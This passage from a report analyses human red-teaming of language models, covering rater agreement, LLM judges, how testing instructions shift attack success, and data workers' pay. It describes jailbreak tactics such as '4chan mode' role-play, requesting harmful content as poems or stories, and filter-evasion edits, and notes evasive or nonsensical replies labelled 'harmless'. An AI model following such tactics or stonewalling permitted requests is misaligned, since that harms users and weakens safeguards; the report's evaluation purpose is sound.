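Some workers mass-produced attacks by filling in the template "tell me an insulting term for X that starts with a Y". A worker can produce dozens of these in an afternoon without learning anything new about the model. Ganguli and colleagues blame the incentives on Mechanical Turk, where people earn more by finishing more tasks. Redwood's contractors also found simple tactics and reused them. Redwood suggested retraining the filter more often, so that old tricks would stop working and contractors would have to look for new ones.

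Paying by the hour would give workers less reason to use templates, but a client may not know how a vendor pays its workers. Redwood couldn't report its contractors' hourly wages because the vendor held the figures.

### Reviewers often disagreed about success

The attackers in Anthropic's study rated about 35% of their own attacks as successful. To find out whether other people would agree, Ganguli and colleagues took 500 attacks on the largest prompted model and 500 on the largest RLHF model, and had three reviewers rate each one. They measured agreement with a statistic called Fleiss's kappa:

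kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two raters each labeled 35% of attacks successful at random, they would agree on about 55% of all attacks (0.35² + 0.65²). At the same 35% rate, a kappa of 0.49 would mean that they agreed on about 77%.

Fleiss's kappa for the attacker and the three reviewers was 0.32 on the five-point scale. Some of this disagreement was trivial, since the measure treats a 3 and a 4 as no closer than a 0 and a 4. When the researchers reduced the ratings to yes (3 or 4) or no, kappa rose to 0.49. Leaving out the attackers' ratings raised it further, to 0.55, so the attackers seem to have judged their own attacks a little differently from the reviewers. Ganguli and colleagues describe the agreement as "poor to fair".

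High agreement wouldn't have made the ratings correct, either. Some workers asked the model for instructions for making a bomb or methamphetamine, and the researchers doubted whether those workers could tell a dangerous answer from a useless one. Three reviewers with no training in chemistry might all rate a confident recipe as a successful attack, even if the recipe wouldn't work. The researchers suggested asking specialist organizations to test such subjects, or letting workers flag conversations that needed an expert.

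Redwood gave its labelers a much tighter rule, which counted death, illness and any injury bad enough to leave a bruise or a cut. Two labelers disagreed on only 0.39% of about 100,000 ordinary story passages, but on 10.2% of the passages that contractors had written to fool the filter. Ordinary passages were easy to agree on because only 2.4% of them contained an injury, while attackers write text that is close to the edge of the definition. A vendor that measures its reviewers' agreement on routine material will probably overstate how well they agree on red-team results.

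Because of a miscommunication with the vendor, labelers had no "Unsure" option for the ordinary test passages. Redwood then removed the option from the adversarial passages to keep the two sets consistent. As a result, labelers marked many borderline passages as describing injuries.

Meta reported much better agreement, an average of 0.92 for its own model. That figure comes from a test separate from the red-teaming exercises, in which raters scored replies to about 2,000 fixed prompts. Meta also used a different statistic, Gwet's AC2, which can be far higher than kappa when violations are rare. For example, if two raters each flag 4% of a model's replies, and half of each rater's flags are on the same replies, they agree on 96% of all replies but on only a third of those that at least one of them flagged. Kappa is then 0.48, while AC1, the basic version of Gwet's measure, is 0.96. Consistent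 with this, Meta's agreement scores were lower on batches from models that broke the rules more often.

### Whether the models became harder to break

Anthropic's two measures produced different results on whether larger models were harder to attack. The workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size. The automatic scores showed that RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other three model types showed no trend. On both measures, rejection sampling made models hard to attack, although the researchers thought these models often stayed harmless by being evasive.

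Anthropic had trained the RLHF models to produce replies that the automatic scorer would rate as harmless, so some improvement in their scores was guaranteed. The workers' ratings didn't have this problem, since workers didn't know which model they were attacking, but the ratings were subjective. Checking whether the improvement was real would have required blind reviews of attacks on all three model sizes, and the outside reviewers saw only attacks on the 52-billion-parameter models.

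Ziegler and colleagues measured how long a contractor took to find one failure. Each day they gave each contractor a randomly chosen version of the filter, without saying which, and had the contractors clock in and out. Two other people checked that each successful passage contained an injury, and a third broke ties. A tool highlighted the words most likely to affect the filter's decision and suggested replacements. With this tool, finding a failure took 13 minutes on average with the original filter and 26 minutes after Redwood had trained the filter on earlier attacks. Without the tool, the time rose from 20 minutes to 44.

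Meta used nearly the same measure turned upside down, the number of violations that each person found per hour. For its 7-billion-parameter model the figure fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds of testing and retraining. Converted into minutes, the results look like this:

| Test | Minutes of work per failure, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood's filter, with the rewriting tool | 13 | 26 |
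| Redwood's filter, without the tool | 20 | 44 |
| Meta's 7-billion-parameter model | 33 | 133 |

The rows don't show that Meta made more progress than Redwood, because the systems, attackers and definitions of failure were different. Even within Redwood's project, the tool alone cut the time needed to break the system by more than a third. A figure such as 26 minutes therefore means little unless the developer also reports who the attackers were and what help they had.

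Redwood's figures are better evidence of improvement, because similar people attacked both versions during the same period. Meta's attackers may have changed along with the model. Practice should help people find violations faster in later rounds, but running out of ideas will slow them down. Meta gives no margin of error and doesn't say whether the same people took part throughout. It also reports that each new version resisted, on average, 90% of the prompts that had caused violations in earlier rounds. Because Meta had trained on data from those rounds, this figure mainly shows that the repairs worked on known problems.

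Training on attacks made no measurable difference to how Redwood's filter performed on ordinary stories. The original and final filters each missed 2 of 2,447 injuries. Surge AI gave the target as "99.999% reliability", and whether the filter came close depends on whether that means the share of injuries caught or the share of accepted sentences that contained no injury. The filter caught 99.92% of injuries, but because injuries were rare to begin with, about 99.998% of the sentences it accepted contained none. The margin of error on the second figure includes the target. Confirming a catch rate of 99.999% would take about 300,000 injuries without a miss, more than a hundred times as many as the test contained.

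Redwood later decided that its first public account of the project had been too positive. It said it had fallen well short of its original aim of a system that never produced an injury as far as anyone could tell. It also suspected that much of the measured gain came from the filter learning to spot the peculiar style of its attackers' text, without becoming much harder to fool in other ways. The doubling of the time attackers needed without the tool is weak evidence against this, since they weren't relying on the tool's suggestions. But Redwood had also trained the filter on passages that contractors wrote by hand, so the filter may have learned their habits as well.

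### What publication allowed others to check

Anthropic released its red-team attacks and the choices between replies that it had used for training. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited the dataset of choices, which had by then helped train more than 200 models. In each pair, the reply that the red teamer had not picked became the "harmless" example. The auditors read 4,200 conversations that ended in one of these "harmless" replies. In 11.8% of them, the model had refused or explained what was wrong with the request. In 44.5%, it had failed to answer, for instance by repeating the question or producing nonsense. In the remaining 43.7%, the reply was still harmful, but less so than the alternative.

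The workers may not have been careless, since often both replies were bad and the screen required them to choose one. But anyone who trusted the label "harmless" would have been wrong about more than four conversations in ten, and a model trained on such data could learn that gibberish is a good answer. Chehbouni and colleagues also found that workers had very different ideas of harm. Some asked about violent crimes and one asked the model what it would write with alphabet soup, but the dataset gives all of these questions equal weight.

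The published data also allows a rough check of the vendor's claims. Surge AI wrote that it had returned "tens of thousands of examples" to Redwood, but on another page it wrote "thousands and thousands". The datasets Redwood used contain about 9,700 passages that people wrote or rewrote, including work by contractors from other sources. Surge AI may have been counting passages that Redwood discarded, or ordinary labels.

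Developers have reasons not to publish this much. Ganguli and colleagues note that red-team data can embarrass a company and reveal sensitive details about its systems. Before releasing their own data, they weighed the risk that people would pick out the nastiest examples to create bad publicity.

Later releases have disclosed different kinds of information. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) came with 537 conversations in which people broke through models' defenses, along with tactics collected during dozens of commercial red-teaming jobs. The release omits the models' replies for safety, so readers can study the attacks but can't rescore them. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes recurring exercises with experts and content specialists who knew particular markets. It reports, among other weaknesses, that languages with little safety training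 could lead to violations.

Public red-teaming datasets have since become easy to find. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), researchers found dataset makers to interview by searching two popular platforms, although many of the lower-ranked results duplicated better-known datasets. Such datasets are useful for testing other models, but readers can't tell from the prompts alone how many hours people worked, what they tried without success, or whether a few of them did nearly all the work.

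### What the crowds found and what they missed

Reviewers sorted a sample of the attacks from Anthropic's campaign by subject. The most common categories were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying, and non-violent wrongdoing such as lying and cheating. Attacks in the last category succeeded comparatively often, perhaps because they were subtler. A small cluster of attacks tried to draw out misinformation in clever ways. Another 916 tried to extract personal information, though some of the addresses the models supplied were invented. Reviewers also often used the label "Other", so the crowd had found things that Anthropic's list of 20 categories didn't cover.

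Meta's testers found that early models would often produce content they otherwise refused if asked for it as a song, story or poem, and that harmful requests worked better when phrased in positive, empowering language. A developer can act on these findings without knowing how often real users would try the same techniques.

The campaigns left large gaps, though. None of Anthropic's 38,961 attacks asked for harmful computer code, such as a program to knock a website offline, even though the models had learned some Python. Ganguli and colleagues thought that a group with more domain experts might have tried this. They could also have mentioned code in the instructions, but they had kept those short to encourage creativity. Meta's exercises were designed to look only for harmful replies in English, although testers could write in other languages.

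Anthropic's staff also found a type of attack that was missing from the crowd's data. The RLHF model would play a malevolent character if they asked it to. When they told it to enter "4chan mode", named after a message board known for racist and sexist posts, it produced the kind of content found there. By the following year, Meta's instructions to its annotators listed role-play among the attack styles to try. Such instructions can direct a crowd only to weaknesses that someone has already noticed.

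Redwood's contractors missed the worst failures. Most of the passages they got past the filter only hinted at an injury, such as a remark implying a past death. One researcher, using the same tool, needed about an hour to get the filter to accept a sentence in which a man's heart explodes and he dies instantly. This doesn't prove that the contractors were less capable, because Redwood had asked them to push the filter's score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, and the easiest way to do that was to make the injury less explicit. Redwood later said that it should have rewarded them for finding the most blatant failures.

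Redwood and Anthropic learned about these gaps because their own staff also attacked the models. Someone reading only the crowd's transcripts would not have learned that "4chan mode" worked. A client that receives a vendor's transcripts and has nobody else attack the model cannot tell what the crowd missed.

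## Experiments that change the testers or their instructions

Anthropic, Redwood and Meta did not repeat their red-teaming campaigns with different instructions or different testers, so their records can't show how much the results depended on either. Other researchers have since varied the instructions, the testers or the people who score the replies, while trying to keep everything else the same. Many of these experiments are small or use software in place of human testers, and together they provide better evidence about scoring replies than about attacking models.

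### How much instructions differ

For their 2026 study of framing, Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 with human attackers and 190 with automated ones. They found thirteen ways in which instructions differ. Four concern the text itself: how narrow a subject it covers, how long it is, whether it gives examples, and whether it defines harm. The other nine concern the job around it:

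- the expertise that testers need;
- the system under attack and how testers reach it;
- what testers may not do;
- whether testers also score the replies;
- how anyone decides that an attack succeeded;
- the format for reporting findings;
- limits on time and attempts;
- whether testers work at the same time or separately;
- pay and other incentives.

Exercises gave testers anywhere from 30 minutes to two weeks. One paid $38 for a short session, and another paid $2,000 for ten hours of professional work. Two exercises that test the same system for the same kind of harm can therefore be run very differently. The review covers only what organizations published, and some of those reports mention red teaming without describing the instructions.

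### When only the instructions change

Feffer and colleagues then tested whether these differences matter. They took five real sets of instructions for human testers, from Anthropic, Meta, the South Korean university KAIST, the AI security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. They used a language model to rewrite each set for three kinds of harm (autonomy, physical and psychological) at three levels of detail, which produced 45 versions. For physical harm, the broadest versions named only that category, the middle ones named loss of life, and the narrowest also emphasized instructions for making the poison ricin.

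The same language model then acted as the tester. For each version, it wrote 100 attacks and refined them with a fixed automatic procedure against each of five models with publicly available weights. This produced 22,500 attacks, 20,812 of them usable. An LLM judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored every reply from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success.

Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. The success rate was 15.1% with definitions of harm and 18.7% without them. Medium-length instructions had the lowest rate, at 14.9%, compared with 18.0% for short ones and 19.2% for long ones. Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to imitate, while a formal definition may trigger a refusal. The explanation for definitions wouldn't apply to people. A language model playing the attacker may refuse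 because of its safety training, but a paid tester who reads the same definition knows better what to look for.

The level of detail had different effects on different harms:

| Area of harm | Broad category | Narrower type | One specific harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |

Against GLM-5.2, the largest of the five models, attacks on physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time with the broad version but only 5.3% with the version that mentioned ricin. A brief that names a notorious danger may direct testers to where developers have put the most protection, making the model look safer than it is. But the two versions differ in subject as well as detail. For instance, the narrower type of autonomy harm was infringement of copyright and other intellectual property, which a model may handle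 differently from other threats to autonomy.

The study also compared how much the instructions and the model affected the success rate. A typical change in the area of harm multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, and a typical change of model by about 1.31. If the success rate started at 17%, the first change would raise it to about 20% and the second to about 21%. Feffer and colleagues conclude that what testers look for matters nearly as much as which model they test.

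That conclusion holds only for the five models in the main experiment. When the researchers added an unnamed leading commercial model, the differences between models became far larger. By the same calculation, a typical change of model multiplied the odds by about 5.7. Differences between briefs can easily obscure a modest difference between two similar models, but they are unlikely to obscure the difference between a weakly protected model and a well-protected one. The features of the instructions that the study measured explained only about 6% of the variation in outcomes.

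The evidence about examples and definitions is weaker than the number of attacks suggests. Feffer and colleagues assigned the area of harm and the level of detail themselves, but the examples and definitions were already in the original documents. Only the Anthropic and UK instructions had examples, and only the Meta and UK instructions had definitions. The comparison of 21.7% with 14.4% is therefore between two documents and the other three, and anything else the two have in common could explain the gap.

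In a repeat of the experiment with a stronger attacker, neither examples nor definitions had a statistically significant effect when the analysis allowed for other differences between the five documents. Both effects became significant once the researchers removed that allowance. They removed it because five documents are too few to separate the effects, but without it, the results for examples and definitions may reflect other differences between the documents. The level of detail had a significant effect either way. The effect of length disappeared when the commercial model was the target.

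One judge scored everything, and the researchers acknowledge that another might have produced completely different rates and that simulations can't replace research with human participants. Their advice that clients have a vendor run two versions of a brief and see whether the findings change is still sound, since rewriting a brief costs almost nothing. They also argue that nobody can interpret an attack success rate without knowing the instructions behind it.

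### Specific instructions for human testers

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google DeepMind campaign that gave human testers detailed instructions. In January 2024, 225 testers held 8,360 conversations with a proprietary model. For each conversation, software assembled instructions from lists, specifying the rule to break, how aggressively to push and what sort of user to imitate. For hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions also specified the race or gender to target. Testers chose the topic. They were paid for their time, so they had no reason to rush, and conversations averaged about 16 turns.

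Weidinger and colleagues examined whether such instructions narrow or widen a search. They sampled up to 4,000 conversations each from their own DeepMind campaign, Anthropic's 2022 campaign and the DEF CON contest, and used software to sort them into 20 groups by content. The looser instructions of the two earlier exercises hadn't produced wider coverage. Anthropic's crowd had concentrated on requests for help with harmful acts and on sexual or violent fiction, and the DEF CON crowd on passwords and private data. The DeepMind testers concentrated on race and gender bias and on medical topics, as instructed. Testers seem to concentrate on certain topics whatever their instructions, but specific instructions let the client choose those topics.

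The same analysis included 3,165 conversations that real users had flagged because a model behaved badly. About 44% of these fell into two groups, one about advice and recommendations and the other about software and images. Those two groups held about 1% of the conversations from each red-teaming exercise, so three quite different crowds of testers all gave very little coverage to the subjects that most often led users to complain. Part of the gap arose because users could do things the DeepMind testers could not, such as upload files, and differences in the models' writing style may have affected the sorting. The comparison also reused old datasets from different models, so it can't isolate the effect of the instructions.

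### Skill at getting a harmful answer

Clients often ask vendors for "experts" without distinguishing between skill at eliciting harmful answers from a model and the knowledge to judge whether an answer really is harmful. A toxicologist might recognize a lethal dose at once but have no idea how to get a guarded chatbot to give one, while a persistent teenager might get the answer without realizing that the dose is lethal.

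*STAR* compared testers with and without one kind of knowledge, the experience of belonging to the group under attack. Testers from the targeted race or gender carried out about half of the attacks involving that group, and outsiders carried out the rest. Members got the model to break the assigned rule in 26% of conversations, and outsiders did so in 29%. When the researchers counted any broken rule, the rates were 41% for members and 35% for outsiders. Neither difference was statistically significant, so membership gave no clear advantage, although the experiment can't rule out a modest one.

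Lived experience looks more useful in a smaller study, *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 people who had attended universities outside Seoul, a group that Koreans often stereotype as less able. In sessions of two hours or more, the participants drew on discrimination they had suffered to devise ways of exposing the same prejudice in chatbots. The study didn't report a matching group of outsiders, so it can't show that outsiders would have done worse. Even if they would have, that wouldn't contradict DeepMind's result. Most Americans know the common stereotypes about race and gender, including those about groups they don't belong to, but someone who hasn't lived with a more local prejudice may not know what to try.

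Professional knowledge may help in a similar way. Kim and colleagues cite research in which medical professionals helped red team health care systems and found clinical risks that technical teams had missed. They also cite evidence that human testers are better than automated attacks at finding biases that depend on context or culture.

According to *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), automated attacks were more successful with expert guidance than when they were random, but mostly against weaknesses that the random attacks had already exposed. This pattern comes from ten combinations of model and subject, with only two models. If it also holds for people, an ordinary crowd could often find a model's weak areas, but its results would understate how easily a skilled attacker could exploit them.

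None of these studies compared crowdworkers with subject experts attacking the same model. A vendor that charges more for chemists or security professionals may well find more faults by using them, but these experiments don't measure how many more.

### Knowledge to judge the answer

Group membership made a clearer difference to scoring. In DeepMind's campaign, reviewers who belonged to the targeted group judged that the model had broken the rule in 45% of conversations about hate speech and stereotypes, compared with 39% for other reviewers. (The paper's text gives 30% for the other reviewers, but its tables show 38% or 39%.) For hate speech alone, the figures were 50% and 41%. For stereotypes, they were 44% and 41%, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

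The two groups of reviewers also objected to different things. Members more often flagged indirect references to their group and supposedly flattering stereotypes. Outsiders seemed more likely to object when the model failed to challenge a user's offensive remark, and more likely to excuse a reply that contained a disclaimer. There is no answer key to show which group was right, though Weidinger and colleagues argue that the people a remark targets have the better claim to judge it. Either way, a vendor could move the reported rate for hate speech by nine percentage points just by changing its reviewers.

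DeepMind also tried a different way of settling disputes. Two reviewers scored each conversation on a four-point scale and wrote down their reasons. If their scores were at least two points apart, a third person read the conversation and both explanations, then gave a separate score. These arbitrators usually weighed the arguments instead of picking a side, and their comments revealed gaps in the rules, such as whether a fictional story can "promote" a stereotype. But overall agreement was only moderate, at 0.50 by Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa. That is about the same as in Anthropic's 2022 campaign, even though DeepMind's instructions were much more specific. The paper doesn't test whether arbitration produced better decisions than a simple majority vote. Scoring this carefully took participants 1,622 hours, slightly more than the 1,614 they spent attacking.

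Two or three reviewers can't reveal how a wider public would divide. If 30% of people consider a reply unsafe, a majority vote of three randomly chosen reviewers would still pass it about 78% of the time, and nothing in the record would indicate a problem. The *DICES Dataset* (2023) contains 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by 123 people whose gender, ethnic group and age the researchers recorded, as well as ratings by in-house safety experts. The researchers set aside 19 of the 123 raters because they doubted the quality of their work. *SimBench* (2025) describes a larger collection of 990 conversations, with 173 raters in the United States and India and about 72 ratings per question. Few clients would pay for so many opinions on every reply, but a vendor could collect them for a sample and report how far people differed.

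As Redwood found, reviewers disagree most about borderline cases. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) deliberately collected prompts that a strong safety filter had misclassified, and had at least two people label 225 of them. After relabeling, 27.5% of the prompts switched between harmful and safe. If most of a vendor's violations are borderline, a second set of reviewers could overturn many of them.

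### Lay reviewers and specialists

The most direct comparison of crowdworkers with trained reviewers concerns emotional support. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had 94 American adults from the recruitment platform Prolific assess a chatbot's replies to people who had posted about their troubles on Reddit. The participants looked for several behaviors, including "endorsement", which means agreeing with the user's version of events or moral judgment of somebody else. Two clinically trained reviewers independently assessed 60 of the replies. When both reviewers found endorsement, a majority of the participants also found it in 18 of 30 cases (60%). When both found none, the participants reported it 14% of the time.

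With so few cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. Endorsement also isn't in itself a violation, since a user may be right to feel wronged. Still, reviewers with these error rates would report violations in about 15% of replies from a model whose true rate was 2%, and in 14% from a model that never broke the rules. Asking whether a reply seemed helpful wouldn't have solved the problem, because the lay participants rated friend-style and therapist-style replies about equally helpful, although the friend-style replies contained more endorsement.

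Specialists don't always agree. The two trained reviewers in this study had a weighted kappa of only 0.40 on endorsement, on a measure of agreement that gives partial credit for near misses. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists each assessed 360 chatbot replies about mental health. Some consistently gave higher scores than others, with gaps of up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale, and they disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Interviews suggested that they had different clinical philosophies, including about how directive a chatbot should be. A vendor that hires one psychiatrist therefore gets that psychiatrist's approach as well as their medical knowledge. A client would need at least two specialists to notice such differences, and would still have to decide which approach its product should follow.

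The client also needs evidence that the specialists are specialists. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) reports on a harmless task, deciding whether the word "they" refers to one person or several. Prolific workers who described themselves as experts in English got 68.5% right, compared with 69.0% for those who didn't and 80.8% for students the researchers recruited locally. The researchers suspect that the platform's question didn't make clear that they wanted people with training in linguistics. A vendor that finds "chemists" by asking workers to tick a box could make the same mistake. Giving candidates a short test with known answers would be safer.

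### LLM judges compared with people

Scoring thousands of conversations by hand is expensive, so researchers often use LLM judges instead. The least favorable recent result comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which compared four such judges with people on replies to automated attacks. The researchers labeled 2,370 replies, and the data vendor Labelbox labeled another 4,272. Another LLM judge had already flagged all 6,642 as harmful, but people judged only 1,437 of them harmful. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the four judges did only slightly better than guessing.

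This test was harder than the ones judges normally face because the researchers left out every reply that the first judge had considered safe. Those included plain refusals, which make up most replies in a typical campaign and which almost any judge gets right. The four judges and the four models under attack were also fairly old. LLM judges may still be useful on ordinary material, but the result shows that one judge's flags can be mostly wrong and that asking another judge is a poor way to check them. False alarms can also reverse conclusions. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the researchers corrected for them.

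LLM judges did better in other studies. In *SARSteer* (2025), people and an LLM judge scored 500 replies from models that process speech and agreed on 454. The judge missed only 3 of the 186 replies that people considered unsafe, but it wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones, or about 14%. For *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two researchers reviewed 240 replies, including extra cases on which judges had disagreed. They marked 108 as ambiguous, often because the tested model had only partly complied. GPT-4o matched their decision on 103 of the other 132.

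In the experiment on instructions, Gemini 3.8 Flash classified about 17% of the simulated attacks as successful. If it wrongly flagged 14% of acceptable replies, as the judge in *SARSteer* did, most of those successes would be false alarms. Its actual error rate may be much lower, but the comparison between instructions depends on that rate.

Judges do better on some subjects than others. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found them generally poor at recognizing unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance and better at recognizing explicit harms such as violence. In *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), judges agreed with people 62% to 71% of the time overall, but less than 60% on self-harm. According to *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the same study found that an apologetic opening alone could shift a judge's preferences by up to 98%. A model might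 therefore score better on a harmful answer by apologizing first.

Language may matter less than the type of harm, at least for widely spoken languages. *IndicSafe* (2026) compared GPT-4o with human reviewers on South Asian safety tests. Agreement, measured by kappa, was between 0.65 and 0.69 in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi. It varied more by type of prompt, from 0.71 for harmful instructions to 0.56 for ambiguous prompts.

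On specialist subjects, how closely LLM judges appear to match experts depends on the measure used. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), an LLM judge and two experts assessed whether chatbots playing counselors had done harm. The judge agreed with the experts on 78% to 87% of replies and flagged more than 91% of those they considered harmful, but kappa, which allows for chance agreement, was only 0.33 to 0.39. In Chi and colleagues' study, newer judges with a detailed scoring guide came closer to the clinically trained reviewers, with a weighted kappa of 0.63 to 0.72 against the average of the reviewers' scores. Averaging removes some of the reviewers' quirks, so this doesn't prove that the judges were better than either reviewer. But it suggests that a good LLM judge with expert guidance may be more useful than a few untrained crowdworkers for some kinds of harm.

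People still need to recheck the scores when several automated judges are used, because the judges agree only in part and may make the same mistakes. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) found only moderate to substantial agreement between pairs of judges, with kappa from 0.47 to 0.66. *A Coin Flip for Safety* measured how often each of its four judges was right on replies that the other three had all misjudged. For three of the judges, the rate was only 17% to 30%.

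### The same job given to two vendors

None of these experiments compared what two vendors found when given the same job. The closest is a small check of one vendor, Labelbox, in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. Labelbox's workers had to pass a ten-question quiz before they started, and the researchers later reviewed 90 of their assignments. The workers and researchers agreed on whether a reply was harmful in 95% of cases. This is some evidence that Labelbox's workers can follow a client's scoring rules, though they only had to judge whether the model had complied, not whether the instructions it gave would work. It doesn't show how well they would attack a model, or whether another vendor's workers would find the same faults.

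Based on the other experiments, two vendors would probably report different rates for the same model. In DeepMind's campaign, changing the reviewers' backgrounds moved the rate for hate speech by nine points. In the simulations, the rates with and without examples in the instructions differed by seven points. If one vendor tests this year's model and another tested last year's, a difference of that size between the two years' rates could come entirely from the vendors. A client could measure the vendors' effect by giving both the same model and brief, then having the same reviewers score all the replies. If it also kept the two lists of faults separate, it could use capture-recapture to estimate how many faults both vendors had missed.

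## What workers, practitioners and investigations report

Researchers running an experiment choose the testers, write the instructions and check the work, but a developer that buys red teaming leaves much of this to the vendor. The developer may never learn how much time the workers had, what they were paid for or whether they had the expertise they claimed. Some workers have described these things to researchers, unions, journalists and lawyers. Most of their accounts are about rating and writing data for AI rather than red teaming, but the same vendors sell both kinds of work.

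### How researchers build red-teaming datasets

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* is based on interviews with 22 people who create red-teaming datasets or reuse existing ones. Fifteen were PhD students, and none was a vendor's crowdworker. The researchers invited 16 people from industry, but only three agreed to take part. The interviews are therefore better evidence about the public datasets a vendor can use than about work inside a vendor.

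Twenty of the 22 participants thought of red teaming as a search through the enormous range of possible prompts. They wanted a high attack success rate and varied prompts that covered as much of that range as possible. The other two thought of it as detecting bad content, such as hate speech, and checked their results against existing labels. Participants seldom asked who would suffer a given harm, and they tended to test for a generic user, not for teenagers or older people.

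Participants who reused a dataset usually accepted its definition of harm. One complained that BeaverTails, a public collection of harmful questions, consisted mostly of the same harmful actions reworded. Another deleted 100 copyright prompts from a benchmark because he disagreed with the labels. Participants who built their own datasets also relied on personal judgment. One team collecting social stigmas kept only those that seemed reasonable to its members and to people living in the United States. A vendor that advertises thousands of test prompts may have taken them from such sources, so a client should ask how many distinct harms they cover.

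Nineteen of the 22 participants tested only single messages, although several participants said that a model that refuses a direct request may comply over a longer conversation. None had worked on red teaming with an expert from outside computer science.

Participants also struggled to decide when an attack had succeeded. They disagreed about whether bomb instructions count as harmful if they wouldn't work. A researcher working abroad was unsure how to score prompts about smoking cannabis because the law there differed from the law in his home country. Eight participants had people check at least some of the results, but most participants described no particular criteria for choosing reviewers. One had hired reviewers on Mechanical Turk to check red-team results and warned that anonymous workers may do rushed, careless work to earn money, but didn't report how often this happened.

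### A survey of American data workers

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, reports on conditions inside vendors. It draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, conducted between April and July 2025, and interviews with 15 of them. The respondents worked for 28 vendors, including Telus, GlobalLogic and Scale AI. Some data workers do red teaming, but the survey doesn't give separate results for them.

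The median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. Among independent contractors, 56% said their training was unpaid, compared with 26% of all respondents. More than half of all respondents said they took qualification tests without pay.

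Most respondents (69%) had a target time for each task, and more than half of those said the time was often too short to do the task accurately. Only 14% thought their employer had made it completely clear what they had to do to stay in good standing. A GlobalLogic worker described having to reach 97% accuracy with guidelines that didn't cover many of the AI replies workers had to rate.

About 46% of respondents said that, several times a week or more, they received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. The summary states that 87% regularly received such tasks, but this seems to include everyone who didn't answer "never".

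The organizers distributed the survey on social media and through workers' networks, so people with complaints were probably more likely to answer. Respondents may also have depended on the work more than most data workers do. Of those surveyed, 45% had no other job, while WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* reports that only about 8% of European data workers in one research project depended entirely on data work as their main source of income. This comparison is rough because the countries and questions differed. The survey's percentages shouldn't be applied to all data workers, but complaints about time limits came from several vendors, so a single bad manager can't explain them all.

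According to Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025), vendors such as Mercor and Surge AI pay some professionals hundreds of dollars an hour for data work. Doctors or lawyers hired for red teaming may therefore work under quite different conditions from those in the survey.

### What each way of paying rewards

Pay affects which attacks are worth a worker's time. Suppose a worker knows a trick that takes 20 minutes and produces a violation 80% of the time. Trying a new kind of attack takes two hours and produces a violation 20% of the time, with a 1% chance of exposing a serious fault that nobody has reported. The table shows the average hourly earnings from each choice under four invented pay schemes.

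| How the vendor pays | Repeating the known trick | Trying a new attack |
|---|---|---|
| $5 for each completed attempt | $15 | $2.50 |
| $20 an hour | $20 | $20 |
| $40 for each accepted violation | $96 | $4 |
| $5,000 prize for a new and serious fault | $0 | $25 |

Paying for each attempt rewards volume, and Anthropic's researchers blamed Mechanical Turk's incentives for the template attacks in their 2022 campaign. *Economics of Sourcing Human Data* (Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) observes that, in data work generally, platforms offering small, low-paid tasks get a lot of unreliable work, while freelance platforms with larger, better-paid jobs are slower but often get better results. The freelance jobs also differ in size and in how much freedom they allow, so pay may not explain the whole difference.

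An hourly wage gives workers no reason to prefer a known trick, although it does reward working slowly. Google DeepMind paid its testers for their time, and they held long conversations. Commercial vendors often combine hourly pay with a time limit, which brings back the pressure to hurry. A Telus worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that someone who spent ten minutes on a video with a five-minute limit was paid for only five. Steve McKinney, a former worker on Scale AI's freelance platform Outlier, alleged in a lawsuit that the company reduced or refused payment when a task ran over its limit, according to *Scale AI Under Fire in Suit Filed by Former Worker*.

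Workers may hide how long they take. The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 data workers for *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026; published in Chinese by ifeng as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*, 2026). One of them, a television writer working for Mercor, feared that the company would remove him for being slow. He switched off the time-tracking software while he read instructions, and when he exceeded the time limit, he stopped the clock and finished the task without pay. He wasn't red teaming, but the same behavior would distort a common red-teaming measure, the time testers take to find each violation. If testers record 30 minutes per violation but spend an hour, the model will seem twice as easy to break as it is.

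Paying only for accepted violations gives workers the strongest incentive to reuse familiar tricks. It also encourages them to submit borderline replies when time is running out. A former Outlier worker described almost exactly this arrangement to AWU-CWA and TechEquity. Workers doing "adversarial probing" had two hours to make a model fail and earned nothing if it didn't. This account is direct evidence that at least one red-teaming project put workers under this pressure, but the worker didn't describe what people submitted as a result.

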